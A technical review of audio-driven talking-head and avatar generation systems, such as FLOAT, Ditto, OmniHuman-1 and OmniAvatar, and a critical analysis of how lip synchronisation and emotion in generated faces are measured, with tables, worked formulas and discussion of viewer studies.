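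First, the encoder splits the portrait into identity and motion. A speech encoder processes the recording, and an emotion recogniser estimates how likely the voice is to be angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad or surprised. The flow-matching network then turns noise into motion codes for 50 frames (two seconds of video) at a time, using the previous 10 frames as context. Finally, the system adds the identity code to each motion code and draws the frames at 512 by 512 pixels. If the recogniser gets the emotion wrong, the user can replace its seven probabilities with a single emotion of their choice.

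FLOAT takes about 10 steps and runs at 41 frames a second on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. Cutting this to two steps raises the speed to only 45 frames a second. The eight extra steps add about 2 milliseconds to the 22 that each frame takes with two steps, so most of the time must go on other work, such as drawing the face. With two steps, the images were still clear, but the heads shook and the expressions were worse.

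Ki and colleagues compared FLOAT with earlier systems on HDTF and on RAVDESS, the dataset of acted emotion. Fifteen participants also rated how natural the emotion looked.

| System | FID, HDTF | SyncNet confidence, HDTF | E-FID, RAVDESS | Natural emotion, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker | 71.95 | 7.31 | 3.50 | 1.80 |
| EDTalk | 50.08 | 7.62 | 3.47 | 2.07 |
| Hallo | 25.36 | 7.58 | 2.49 | 2.67 |
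| FLOAT | 21.10 | 8.22 | 1.37 | 3.77 |

FLOAT had an advantage on RAVDESS because it trained on 22 of the dataset's 24 actors and the test used the other two. EDTalk and SadTalker also produced smaller pictures. Even so, the gap in the ratings is large for a panel of that size.

When Ki and colleagues replaced flow matching with diffusion in their network, FLOAT, image quality stayed about the same but lip sync worsened. SyncNet distance rose from 7.29 to at least 9.05, even with 50 steps. VASA-1 produces accurate lip movements with diffusion, so the worse sync may be due more to FLOAT's particular network than to the choice of method. FLOAT also has trouble with glasses and with portraits turned more than about 20 degrees to the side, and its seven emotion categories leave out subtler emotions such as shyness.

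*Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) generates the movements of LivePortrait's keypoints, which PC-Talk also uses. Each frame of motion takes 265 numbers, about a sixtieth of what EMO generates. Ditto also receives an emotion label, and removing it lowered SyncNet confidence from 8.07 to 6.31. The label apparently makes lip movements easier to predict too, since the network no longer has to average over several moods.

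On an A100, Ditto needed 0.64 seconds to produce each second of video, while Hallo needed 53. In live use, Ditto took 0.90 seconds and showed its first frame after 385 milliseconds. But its compact code seems to make the motion less natural. Ten viewers preferred Ditto for picture quality and lip synchronisation, yet it won only 49% of its comparisons for natural expression and head movement, against 59% for both Hallo2 and EchoMimic, which also generates the picture. Li and colleagues suspect that their motion code smooths away small, quick movements.

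### From the face to the body

A large video model can make a person in a portrait raise a hand, which a system that animates facial keypoints can't do, because the video model has learned from general footage how people and objects move. The difficulty is training it to follow a voice without degrading its ability to generate such movement.

*OmniHuman-1* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes use of footage that developers normally discard because the lips don't match the sound or the body is partly hidden. Only 13% of the 18,700 hours that the ByteDance researchers collected passed tests for these problems. They trained the model on the rest using text descriptions instead of speech. They added speech in a second stage and body poses in a third. Poses came last and made up the smallest share of training because a model that is given exact arm positions tends to learn less from the voice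 about how to move.

Lin and colleagues tried three mixtures of data, using speech in a tenth, half or all of the training. Twenty viewers compared the results, and 70% of their choices favoured the half-speech mixture overall. Using speech in all of the training limited movement, and the model sometimes failed on complicated pictures. With speech in only a tenth, the movement followed the voice poorly. The finished model accepts anything from a close-up to a full-length picture and can show a person singing while playing an instrument.

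Gan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniAvatar*, who are not the team behind EAT, adapted Wan2.1, a general video model with 14 billion parameters. Retraining every layer made the video static or unrealistic, and training only the audio layers gave poor lip synchronisation. Their compromise was low-rank adaptation, which keeps each large matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

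If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. OmniAvatar's corrections have a rank of 128, so $A$ would be 5,000 by 128 and $B$ would be 128 by 5,000, and together they would contain about 1.3 million. OmniAvatar adds the speech features across the whole picture so that the body can respond, not only the lips. The user describes the emotion, gestures and background in text.

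Long videos are harder for these models than for VASA-1 or FLOAT. They generate a video in segments, each continuing from the last few frames of the one before, so a slight change in skin colour or face shape can carry over and grow. In 30-second tests of OmniHuman-1, versions trained less with the reference picture developed noise and colour shifts in the background and kept the person's identity less well. OmniAvatar supplies the original portrait again for every segment and overlaps neighbouring segments by 13 frames. When Li and colleagues animated stylised portraits with Hallo and Hallo2, wrinkles and strange shadows built up over time. Motion-based systems such as VASA-1 and FLOAT take the person's appearance from the original portrait in every frame, so such errors are less likely to build up.

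Strong guidance gave OmniHuman-1's characters pronounced wrinkles, while weak guidance harmed lip synchronisation and expression. Lin and colleagues start with strong guidance and reduce it as the model removes the noise. When they trained the model with too few body poses, its characters gestured so often and so intensely that their hands blurred and their fingers were distorted.

### A head that can be viewed from any side

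Gaussian splatting represents a head as many soft-edged blobs in 3D, each with a position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. The system animates the head by moving and adjusting the blobs. A viewer can see the same performance from any angle, which is useful in games and virtual reality.

*EmoDiffTalk* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) controls such a head with action units. One network estimates the units from speech, and a diffusion model turns them into movements of the face. For a text instruction such as "the person is sad", another network selects which units to strengthen. If $E$ is the strength of a unit, the system replaces it with $(1+\alpha)E$ when the unit belongs to the emotion and with $(1-\beta)E$ when it doesn't. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, a lowered lip corner goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and a raised one from 0.4 to 0.2. A unit at zero stays at zero, so by this formula the instruction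 can't add a movement that the first network didn't detect in the speech.

EmoDiffTalk's landmark distance on one dataset was 3.56, almost the same as the 3.62 of EmoTalk3D, an earlier Gaussian system. It beat SadTalker and EAMM by more, partly because it builds the head from pictures of the person taken from several angles, while those systems animate a single portrait. Needing several pictures also makes it less convenient. Liu and colleagues trained the system in about three days on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

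### Live avatars in 2026

By late 2026, large video models could also generate people live. Most of these models were designed for short clips and use both earlier and later frames to generate each frame. A live system can't do that, because the later frames don't exist yet. Developers therefore train a faster "student" model to imitate the large one in a few steps, using only what has already happened. They also train it on its own output, so that it learns to handle its own errors.

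*Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) applies this method to LTX-2, a large model that generates sound and picture together. The student model runs 33 times as fast as LTX-2 and produces about a minute of synchronised speech and video in real time on one H200, a data-centre GPU. *Vorch-Streamer* (2026) describes a system that generates a speaking person from text and needs no recording or portrait. In tests of about two minutes, it generated 27 frames a second, using four steps for each block of video.

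Earlier systems worked from a recording with a fixed end, but a model that generates the voice as it goes must also detect whether the requested speech is complete. *OmniMate* (2026) addresses this problem for conversations with several turns, and also generates gestures and background sounds. Vorch-Streamer uses a language model to plan which words belong in each block.

Users can also change a performance while it is running. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (October 2026), a survey, describes Vidu S1, which lets a user redirect a character by voice, and Vidu S2, which also accepts new reference material during the video. For systems like these, the delay between an instruction and the character's response matters as much as the frame rate.

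*InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that existing live systems still had difficulty keeping a person's appearance stable. Its own system can run for an arbitrarily long time. It is less clear how well the new models convey a chosen emotion, because the headline results for Omni-LiveAvatar and Vorch-Streamer concern picture quality, sound, synchronisation and the person's appearance.

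### What runs on a home computer

Some of these systems have public code. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), a collection of test videos for deepfake detectors, lists Hallo's code under the permissive MIT licence, and Li and colleagues released the code for Ditto. Microsoft's VASA-1 and Alibaba's EMO were unavailable to other researchers, so Ki and colleagues could compare FLOAT only with those two systems' demonstration videos.

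The table gives speeds from the original papers, except Hallo's, which Li and colleagues measured. Ditto's and Hallo's frame rates are converted from processing time at 25 frames a second.

| System | What it generates | Frames per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1 | motion | up to 40 live | one RTX 4090, consumer |
| FLOAT | motion | 41 | one V100, data centre |
| Ditto | motion | about 28 live | one A100, data centre |
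| EMO | picture | 0.7 to 0.8 | one A100, data centre |
| Hallo | picture | about 0.5 | one A100, data centre |
| Omni-LiveAvatar | picture and sound | real time | one H200, data centre |

Published speeds depend on what the developers include in their timing. The survey lists MuseTalk, a lip-dubbing system, at 30 frames a second on a V100 GPU. But in the Ditto tests, MuseTalk took 2.2 seconds to produce each second of video on the faster A100.

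Memory is the other constraint. VASA-1's two networks have about 229 million parameters, which fit in half a gigabyte at two bytes each. OmniAvatar's base model needs 28 gigabytes at the same precision, more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 graphics card. A home user can compress such a model or keep part of it in the computer's main memory, but both can reduce quality or speed. Training requires far more memory. Gan and colleagues trained OmniAvatar on 64 A100 GPUs, whereas FLOAT's two training stages took about eleven days on one.

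## How is lip synchronisation measured, and do the scores match what viewers see?

Researchers mostly judge lip synchronisation with automatic scores. Some scores use SyncNet, a network that checks whether mouth movements match the audio, and others compare the generated mouth with footage of the real speaker. The scores take little computation, and most papers report at least one. But SyncNet sometimes rates generated faces above real ones, and viewers often prefer systems that score worse.

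### SyncNet distance and confidence

To score a whole clip with SyncNet, an evaluator shifts the sound against the picture one frame at a time and averages the distance between the mouth and sound codes at each shift. SyncNet distance is the smallest of these averages. SyncNet confidence is the median of the averages minus the smallest, so it measures how much worse the match gets when the timing is wrong. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (Quignon, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 21 shifts, from 10 frames early to 10 frames late.

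| Clip | −2 frames | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | SyncNet distance | SyncNet confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| C | 14 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 12 − 7 = 5 |

Clip A is well synchronised. In clip B the mouth fits its own sound just as well, but it also fits the wrong sound nearly as well, which might happen if the mouth barely moves. Clip C is clip A with the sound one frame out, and it gets the same distance and confidence because a constant delay changes only the shift at which the distance is smallest. At 25 frames a second, the sound could be 0.4 seconds out, far more than viewers tolerate, without affecting either score.

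### Comparing the mouth with a real one

Mouth landmark distance, the average gap between matching lip landmarks, needs a recording of the real speaker saying the same words. With $K$ landmarks and $T$ frames, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert x_{t,k} - \hat{x}_{t,k}\rVert,$$

where $x$ is a point in the real video and $\hat{x}$ the same point in the generated one. Whole-face landmark distance uses points all over the face.

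Suppose the real lower lip drops by 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 and 0 pixels over six frames, and the generated lip makes the same movement one frame later: 0, 0, 4, 8, 4 and 0. The differences are 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67 pixels. The average viewer wouldn't notice this 40-millisecond delay, but a mouth that never opened would get the same score.

Quignon and colleagues raise this objection to mouth distance. Their objection to the whole-face version is stronger, because that version also penalises natural head movements that differ from the recorded ones.

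Results tables usually include some picture scores as well. PSNR converts the average squared difference between real and generated pixels, $\text{MSE}$, into decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means that the generated frames are closer to the recorded ones. EDTalk's 21.6 dB on MEAD corresponds to a typical error of about 21 brightness levels out of 255, and Wav2Lip's 19.9 dB to about 26. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and reaches 1 for identical pictures. Both scores fall when the generated head turns differently from the recorded one.

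FID needs no matching frames. An image-recognition network extracts features from a set of real frames and a set of generated ones, and FID compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. For a single feature with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ it would be

$$(\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2,$$

so averages of 10 and 13 and spreads of 4 and 2 give $9 + 4 = 13$. FVD does the same with a network that processes video. Lower is better for both. Shuffling the frames of a video would leave its FID unchanged, and FID is unreliable on small sets of clips, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

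### Better than real

On MEAD, real footage has a SyncNet confidence of 7.364, while EDTalk scores 8.115 and Wav2Lip scores 8.774. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the generated videos are better synchronised with the speech than the real footage is.

The most likely explanation is that both systems were trained against a judge similar to the SyncNet used for scoring. Real people mumble, swallow consonants and talk through half-closed lips, so the judge's code for a real mouth isn't always the closest match to its code for the sound. Suppose the judge gives the real mouth a match of 0.80 for a softly spoken "meeting", and gives a fuller, more typical mouth 0.96. The synchronisation losses are $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$ and $-\ln 0.96 = 0.04$, so this loss pushes the generated mouth away from the real one. Wav2Lip's penalty on pixel differences only partly counteracts this. The judge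 and SyncNet are different networks, but they were trained on the same task in much the same way, so a mouth that scores well with one tends to score well with the other.

EDTalk's tests give an idea of how large this effect is. Removing the synchronisation loss roughly halved its SyncNet confidence but raised its mouth distance by only 6%, from 1.537 to 1.626. The loss changed the score far more than the position of the lips, though some of the difference could be better timing that landmark distance doesn't capture well. The version of EDTalk that copies lip movements from video places the lips more accurately than the audio version, but has a lower SyncNet confidence.

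Training against a judge isn't the only way to beat reality, since VASA-1 did so mainly through speech guidance.

SyncNet's scores for real footage didn't match viewers' ratings. Tan and colleagues asked 20 people to rate lip synchronisation in 10 videos from each of several systems, including TalkLip, which uses a lip-reading network in training, and IP-LAP, which predicts landmarks.

| System | SyncNet confidence on MEAD | Viewers' rating for lip synchronisation, out of 5 |
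|---|---|---|
| EAMM | 1.762 | 3.49 |
| IP-LAP | 4.156 | 3.42 |
| TalkLip | 5.724 | 3.31 |
| EAT | 7.984 | 3.85 |
| EDTalk | 8.115 | 4.13 |
| Real video | 7.364 | 4.74 |

EAT and EDTalk have the highest confidence scores and the highest viewer ratings among the generated faces, so the confidence score has some value. But viewers rated EAMM slightly above TalkLip, even though its confidence score is less than a third of TalkLip's, and they rated real video well above all the generated faces.

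SyncNet scores also depend on the file format. When Quignon and colleagues changed only the audio compression in the HDTF videos, distance and confidence moved by 0.4 on average and by as much as 1.2 in some clips. Changing the video compression had a similar effect. People noticed no difference. By comparison, EDTalk's lead over EAT on MEAD is 0.13. Random changes in single clips may largely cancel out over a whole test set, but the effect of a consistent difference in format between two systems would not.

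### THEval: 17 systems and 3,519 ratings

In November 2025, Quignon and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far of these scores with human preference. They collected 5,011 clips in six languages from 31 YouTube channels and used them to test 17 systems, which produced about 85,000 videos. Eight of the systems, including Wav2Lip, SadTalker, FLOAT and OmniAvatar, work from speech, and the other nine copy movement from a video.

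Viewers saw two videos with the same sound and chose the one that looked more realistic. With real footage counted as an eighteenth entry, there are 153 possible pairs. The 3,519 ratings are 23 times that number, which suggests 23 people each judged every pair once. Their agreement was fairly high (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The researchers then compared each score's ranking of the systems with the viewers' ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

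$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ the difference between a system's two ranks. If viewers rank four systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and a score ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite ones −1.

| Score | Correlation with preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SyncNet confidence | −0.164 | −0.613 to 0.388 |
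| SyncNet distance | −0.269 | −0.675 to 0.282 |
| Mouth landmark distance | 0.227 | −0.389 to 0.759 |
| Whole-face landmark distance | 0.231 | −0.392 to 0.775 |
| FID | 0.210 | −0.344 to 0.710 |
| FVD | 0.289 | −0.321 to 0.782 |
| THEval, lip synchronisation only | 0.404 | −0.143 to 0.775 |
| THEval, head movement only | 0.763 | 0.418 to 0.942 |
| THEval, mouth picture quality only | 0.765 | 0.498 to 0.917 |
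| THEval, all eight parts | 0.870 | 0.648 to 0.967 |

THEval is the researchers' own score. Three of its parts use existing networks to rate the look of the whole picture, the face and the mouth. Three measure how much the lips, head and eyebrows move. One checks that the lips keep still during silences of at least 0.3 seconds, and one checks that the mouth opens wider when the voice gets louder. THEval then compares each measurement with the same measurement on real footage,

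$$s = 1 - \frac{|\text{generated} - \text{real}|}{\text{real}},$$

and averages the eight results.

Under this rule, no generated video can score higher than real video. Applied to the SyncNet confidences on MEAD, it would give Wav2Lip $1 - 1.410/7.364 = 0.81$ and EDTalk 0.90, because Wav2Lip's confidence exceeds that of real video by more. FLOAT and OmniAvatar lose points on THEval for exaggerated mouth movement. Wav2Lip came last of the 17 methods, with 0.65, and LivePortrait came first, with 0.93.

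The result is less decisive than it looks from the number of videos, because each system contributes only one point to a correlation, however many clips it generates. With about 17 points, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The intervals for both SyncNet scores run from clearly negative to clearly positive. Quignon and colleagues write of a negative correlation between SyncNet scores and preference, but they found no reliable correlation.

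The minus sign in the −0.269 result for SyncNet distance is ambiguous, because lower distances are better and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers reversed such scores before comparing them. If they didn't, viewers tended slightly to prefer the systems with better distances.

The viewers answered a question about realism, not about lips. Wav2Lip redraws only the mouth, so a still portrait keeps a frozen head, and people may have rejected it for that reason alone. The strongest individual parts of THEval, mouth picture quality and head movement, are consistent with this explanation. The part meant to measure lip synchronisation reached only 0.404, with an interval that also includes zero. It is a crude measure in any case, because the lips are shut for the *m* of "meeting" although the voice is sounding, and a loud "ee" needs a wide mouth more than an open one.

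The figure of 0.870 has its own weaknesses. Quignon and colleagues say they chose the eight parts with human preference in mind, and they tested the total only on their own ratings, not on other viewers or systems. They did avoid the worst risk, fitting the weights to the ratings, by giving every part the same weight.

The published p-values are also consistent with 18 data points for THEval but only 16 or 17 for the older scores. Real footage was apparently included as an extra data point only for THEval, which gives it a perfect score by definition. If viewers also ranked real footage first, leaving it out would lower THEval's overall correlation with viewers' rankings only from 0.870 to about 0.85, but would lower the correlation for its lip synchronisation part from 0.40 to about 0.29.

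THEval probably predicts overall preference better than SyncNet confidence does, since their intervals don't overlap. Its advantage over FID, FVD and landmark distance is less certain because its interval overlaps with theirs.

### Aligning the videos before comparing them

A frame-by-frame comparison can't tell a slightly late mouth from a closed one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally-Aligned Evaluation for Audio-Driven Talking Head Generation*, address this by letting the timing stretch a little. Their method, Soft-DTW, pairs frames of the generated video with frames of the real one. One frame may pair with several, but the order must stay the same. If $\pi$ is one way of pairing them and $d$ the distance between two paired frames, the total is

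$$-\gamma \log \sum_{\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{(t,s)\in\pi} d(F_t, G_s)\right),$$

which they divide by the length of the longer video. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, only the best pairing matters. In the lower-lip example, the late movement 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 can pair perfectly with the real 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, so its distance falls from 2.67 to 0. The mouth that never opens stays at 2.67.

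Zhang and colleagues applied this to existing measures of picture similarity, identity, synchronisation and motion. They tested 20 systems, EDTalk among them, on 600 clips from seven datasets, including cartoons, sculptures and animals. Lip-focused systems such as Wav2Lip and MuseTalk led clearly on ordinary SyncNet scores, but their lead in SyncNet distance narrowed once the timing could stretch. Rankings for motion changed more. Systems that separate the parts of facial motion, as EDTalk does, looked smoothest from one frame to the next, but those that generate the whole face together came closer to real head movements and expressions over a full clip.

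The lip specialists' lead may still be real, because the narrower gap may only reflect a less sensitive test. The formula puts no limit on the stretching, so a mouth half a second late could also get a near-perfect distance if the clip began and ended in silence. This does little harm when scoring head movement, but a lip synchronisation score is supposed to detect such delays. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining scores over time can hide brief faults. They collected no human ratings, so nobody yet knows whether the aligned scores agree better with viewers' judgements.

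### Timing, readability and expressiveness

Lee and colleagues suggest splitting lip synchronisation into three qualities: timing, readability (whether the mouth shapes fit the sounds) and expressiveness (whether the lips move more when the voice is louder). They tested their ideas on plain 3D face meshes rather than photorealistic video.

In one experiment comparing timing with expressiveness, 28 people heard forceful speech with two animated faces and chose the one whose lips corresponded better to the speech. One face had accurate timing but weak lip movements. The other's lip movements were as forceful as the voice, but the sound ran 100 milliseconds ahead of them, twice the limit that Lee and colleagues cite for early sound. Viewers chose the second face 82.6% of the time. This shows that a face with nearly perfect timing can still look wrong, but not that timing rarely matters, because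 the contrast in force was extreme.

Lee and colleagues also align the two videos to measure timing, but they keep the size of the shift. Their software matches each opening and closing of the generated mouth with the corresponding one in the recording and averages the time gaps. The late lip in the example would score 40 milliseconds. Three existing 3D systems averaged between 50 and 62 milliseconds.

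One measure of expressiveness is the correlation between a clip's loudness and its lip movement, each taken relative to the same speaker's average. In faces reconstructed from MEAD videos, the correlation was 0.42. FaceFormer, a 3D system trained on calmer speech, scored only 0.06, and adding MEAD to its training raised this to 0.35. The target is the 0.42 measured from real speakers rather than 1, because people don't move their lips in strict proportion to their volume.

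The readability score compares encodings of the speech and the moving mesh, much as SyncNet does. When 16 people ranked recorded faces and the output of three systems, their preferences had a correlation of 0.437 with this score, compared with 0.166 for the usual distance between points on the lips. The higher correlation is still only moderate, and the panel was small.

Like SyncNet, the readability score can be higher for generated faces than for recorded ones. The recorded faces in one dataset score 0.409. FaceFormer scored 0.368 on the same dataset at first, and 0.463 after Lee and colleagues trained it with a loss based on the same kind of codes that the score uses. Switching to a newer metric therefore doesn't remove the problem if developers train their models to do well on it.

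### What a careful evaluator would report

No single number covers all this, but a short set of measures covers most of it.

| Question | Measure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the lips on time? | SyncNet's best shift, plus the average gap between real and generated mouth openings | a few tens of milliseconds at most |
| Do the mouth shapes fit the words? | mouth landmark distance after alignment, plus SyncNet confidence | low distance; confidence close to that of real footage |
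| Does the mouth follow the voice's force? | correlation of loudness and lip movement, plus lip stability in silence | close to real footage |
| Is the picture convincing? | FID and FVD on the same clips for every system | low |
| Do viewers agree? | paired comparisons that include real video | chosen nearly as often as real video |

SyncNet confidence is still worth reporting, because a very low value can reveal lips that don't follow the speech. Evaluators shouldn't use it to choose between systems that all score near or above real footage, especially if one of them was trained against a similar model. Every file, including the real ones, should have the same crop, frame rate and compression. Evaluators should also limit the alignment, for example to the delays that viewers tolerate, and publish an interval with each average.

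Viewers should answer separate questions about lip synchronisation and realism. For the synchronisation question, the evaluator can crop the videos to the lower face so that a frozen head or a blurred background doesn't influence the answers. A few real clips with the sound shifted by 100 or 200 milliseconds would show whether the viewers can detect bad synchronisation.

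## How is the emotion in a generated face measured?

Someone who asks for an angry face wants viewers to see anger, so the natural test is to ask viewers. That takes time and money, so most papers rely on emotion accuracy, the share of generated clips that an automatic classifier assigns to the intended emotion. The evaluator generates clips of the test actors from MEAD, the dataset of acted emotional speech, with a known emotion for each clip. If $y_n$ is the intended emotion of clip $n$ and $\hat{y}_n$ the classifier's answer, the score over $N$ clips is

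$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

### The classifier

EDTalk's 67.32% comes from a classifier called Emotion-FAN, which Meng, Peng and colleagues (2019) described in *Frame attention networks for facial expression recognition in videos*. It turns each picture of the face into a list of features $f_i$. An angry speaker may look neutral for half a clip, so the network then decides how much each frame should count. It gives every frame a first weight $\alpha_i$, averages the frames with these weights to get $f'_v$, and compares each frame with that average to get a second weight $\beta_i$. The final description of the clip is

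$$f_v = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i\,[f_i : f'_v]}{\sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i},$$

where the colon joins two lists end to end.

Suppose one feature measures how far the brows are lowered, and its values in three frames are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A plain average is 0.37. With combined weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it becomes 0.74, so one frame with a strong scowl can decide the label for the whole clip. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the same clip played backwards would get the same label. Emotion accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether anger builds and fades at a natural pace.

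Meng and colleagues' network classified emotions with 99.69% accuracy on CK+, a set of laboratory clips in which people move from a neutral face to a full expression. On clips from films and television, with varied lighting and head poses, its accuracy was 51.18%. Both tests had seven categories, but MEAD has eight, so the network needs further training before it can be used on MEAD. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned it on MEAD's training actors to test EAT, their label-controlled system. Tan and colleagues say only that their version was pretrained.

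### Reading the scale

Random guessing among eight emotions would be correct 12.5% of the time. The eight systems without emotional control in the EDTalk comparison score between 12.12% and 17.34%, about what you would expect if the intended emotion had no effect on the generated face. Real footage scores 79.65%, so the classifier's answer differs from the label on about one real clip in five. The useful range is therefore 12.5% to about 80%, and EDTalk's score is 82% of the way up that range.

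You can't tell from the average which emotions a system gets right. A system that got five of the eight emotions right every time and guessed at random on the other three would score 67.2%, almost exactly EDTalk's result.

A generator can also score higher than real footage, because it can show anger more plainly than the actors did. An intermediate version of EAT reached 84% emotion accuracy, while the finished version reached 67% on the same test. Gan and colleagues explain that the intermediate version's expressions were intense but strayed from the real footage. The finished version was closer to the footage, with a mouth landmark distance of 2.22 instead of 2.36, so a developer who looked only at emotion accuracy would have kept the less faithful version.

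Scores from different papers are hard to combine, even when the test actors are the same.

| System | Emotion accuracy in the EAT paper | Emotion accuracy in the EDTalk paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 17.87% | 13.69% |
| EAMM | 49.85% | 31.08% |
| EAT | 75.43% | 64.40% |
| Real video | 84.37% | 79.65% |

The score for real video differs by nearly five points between the two papers, presumably because the teams used different versions of the classifier or different clips. The score for EAMM, which copies expressions from a reference video, differs by 19 points. Rescaling each column so that chance is 0% and real video is 100% doesn't fix this, since EAT would score 88% in one paper and 77% in the other. EDTalk's lead over EAT is about three points, which is smaller than these differences between papers.

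### Scores that don't name an emotion

Tan and colleagues also treat whole-face landmark distance as a measure of emotion, though it is an imprecise one. Of the 68 landmarks in a common scheme, 10 lie on the brows. If a generated face omits a frown that should have lowered those points by 3 pixels, the average error rises by only $30/68 = 0.44$ pixels. A head one pixel too far to the left adds a full pixel, unless the evaluator aligns the faces first. In the EDTalk tests, EAMM had a worse whole-face distance than Wav2Lip (2.413 against 2.138), although the classifier recognised more than twice as many of EAMM's emotions.

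E-FID, the distance between the expression statistics of real and generated video, can miss a different kind of error. It compares the two sets of clips as wholes, without matching each generated clip to its real counterpart. If a system made every angry clip happy and every happy clip angry, the statistics could match perfectly while emotion accuracy fell to zero. In the GemTalk tests by Hu and colleagues, SadTalker had a slightly better E-FID than EDTalk, 6.63 against 6.69, even though its emotion accuracy was 17% and EDTalk's was 56%.

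Action units allow a more specific comparison. Software estimates the strength of each muscle movement in the generated face, and the evaluator averages the differences from the target:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k - \hat{a}_k|.$$

Lyu and colleagues used this measure to check whether AUHead's finished videos followed the action units it had predicted from the voice. As they strengthened the guidance, the error fell and emotion accuracy rose, so the two measures gave consistent results.

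However, the average error can be low even for a blank face, because most units are inactive at any moment. If 7 of 24 units should be active at a strength of 0.5 and the generated face shows none of them, the average error over all 24 is only $3.5/24 \approx 0.15$. Recall is the share of active units that the generated face shows, so it would be zero and reveal the failure. Lyu and colleagues list recall and precision among their measures for this or a similar reason.

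Another option is to describe the expression with two numbers, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how agitated). On a scale from −1 to 1, strong anger might lie at $(-0.6, 0.7)$, fear at $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and mild irritation at $(-0.3, 0.3)$. If the target were strong anger, a system that drew fear would have an error of 0.1, while one that drew mild irritation would have an error of 0.5. These measures suit tests of intensity, but the error can be small even when a system confuses two unpleasant, agitated emotions.

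### EDTalk's twenty viewers

The twenty people who rated lip synchronisation for Tan and colleagues also named the emotion in each video and rated its realism from 1 to 5. The table shows their answers next to the classifier's, which come from the larger MEAD test.

| System | Classifier | Viewers | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkLip | 14.0% | 19.7% | 3.14 |
| IP-LAP | 17.3% | 17.6% | 3.13 |
| EAMM | 31.1% | 44.3% | 3.26 |
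| EAT | 64.4% | 59.7% | 3.75 |
| EDTalk | 67.3% | 64.5% | 4.92 |
| Real video | 79.7% | 75.6% | 4.81 |

The viewers ranked the emotional systems in the same order as the classifier did, which is the best evidence that emotion accuracy reflects the emotion people see. They also missed about a quarter of the emotions in real video, so many of the classifier's errors on real footage probably come from ambiguous performances.

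The panel was too small to separate the best systems. Twenty people and ten videos give 200 answers per system, though a few may be missing, since a figure such as 59.7% can't come from exactly 200. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 9.5 points for EDTalk's 4.8-point lead over EAT and about 9 points for the 11-point gap between EDTalk and real video. The true margins are wider because the answers cover only ten videos.

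The realism ratings are harder to believe. EDTalk scored higher than real people, with an average of 4.92, which requires at least 92% of its ratings to be fives. But the same viewers rated its lip synchronisation well below that of real video, and the teeth in its videos were blurred. I don't think the ratings show that its generated faces look more real than real ones.

The panels in the FLOAT and GemTalk studies rated EDTalk's expressions much lower. The studies used different questions and clips, but each panel preferred the system built by the team that recruited it.

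The EDTalk++ paper adds no new evidence from viewers, because Tan and colleagues reprint EDTalk's ratings under the new system's name. The ratings are identical, and a second panel would be very unlikely to rate a different system exactly the same.

Viewers' ratings don't always match classifier results. In the GemTalk tests, the classifier recognised 55.9% of EDTalk's emotions and 49.4% of those from DICE-Talk, a 2025 emotional talking-face system. But the fifty viewers rated DICE-Talk's emotional expression higher, at 3.58 compared with 3.11 for EDTalk. They judged portraits from outside the training datasets, and they also found EDTalk's motion much less smooth, which may have affected how they rated its expressions.

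### Four actors, and a classifier that knows their colleagues

The usual MEAD test uses four actors, two men (M003 and M030) and two women (W009 and W015). Reserving these four for testing keeps their faces out of the training data and lets researchers compare systems on the same people. But results from four actors are weak evidence of how a system will perform on other people.

A full set of recordings from four actors would contain 2,680 clips. If the clips were independent, a score of 67% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Clips of the same person resemble each other, though. If the scores for the four actors were 80%, 70%, 62% and 57%, the average would still be 67%, but the margin of error for a new group of people would be about 16 points. Even a lead on all four actors could be due to chance, because with two equally good systems, one or the other would lead on all four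 one time in eight. Papers seldom give scores for each actor, which would at least show whether a lead is consistent.

Panels of viewers are also often shown only a few faces. In the AUHead study, Lyu and colleagues showed 25 people 32 clips, one for each combination of eight emotions and four identities. Each question therefore received 800 answers, but those answers covered only four faces.

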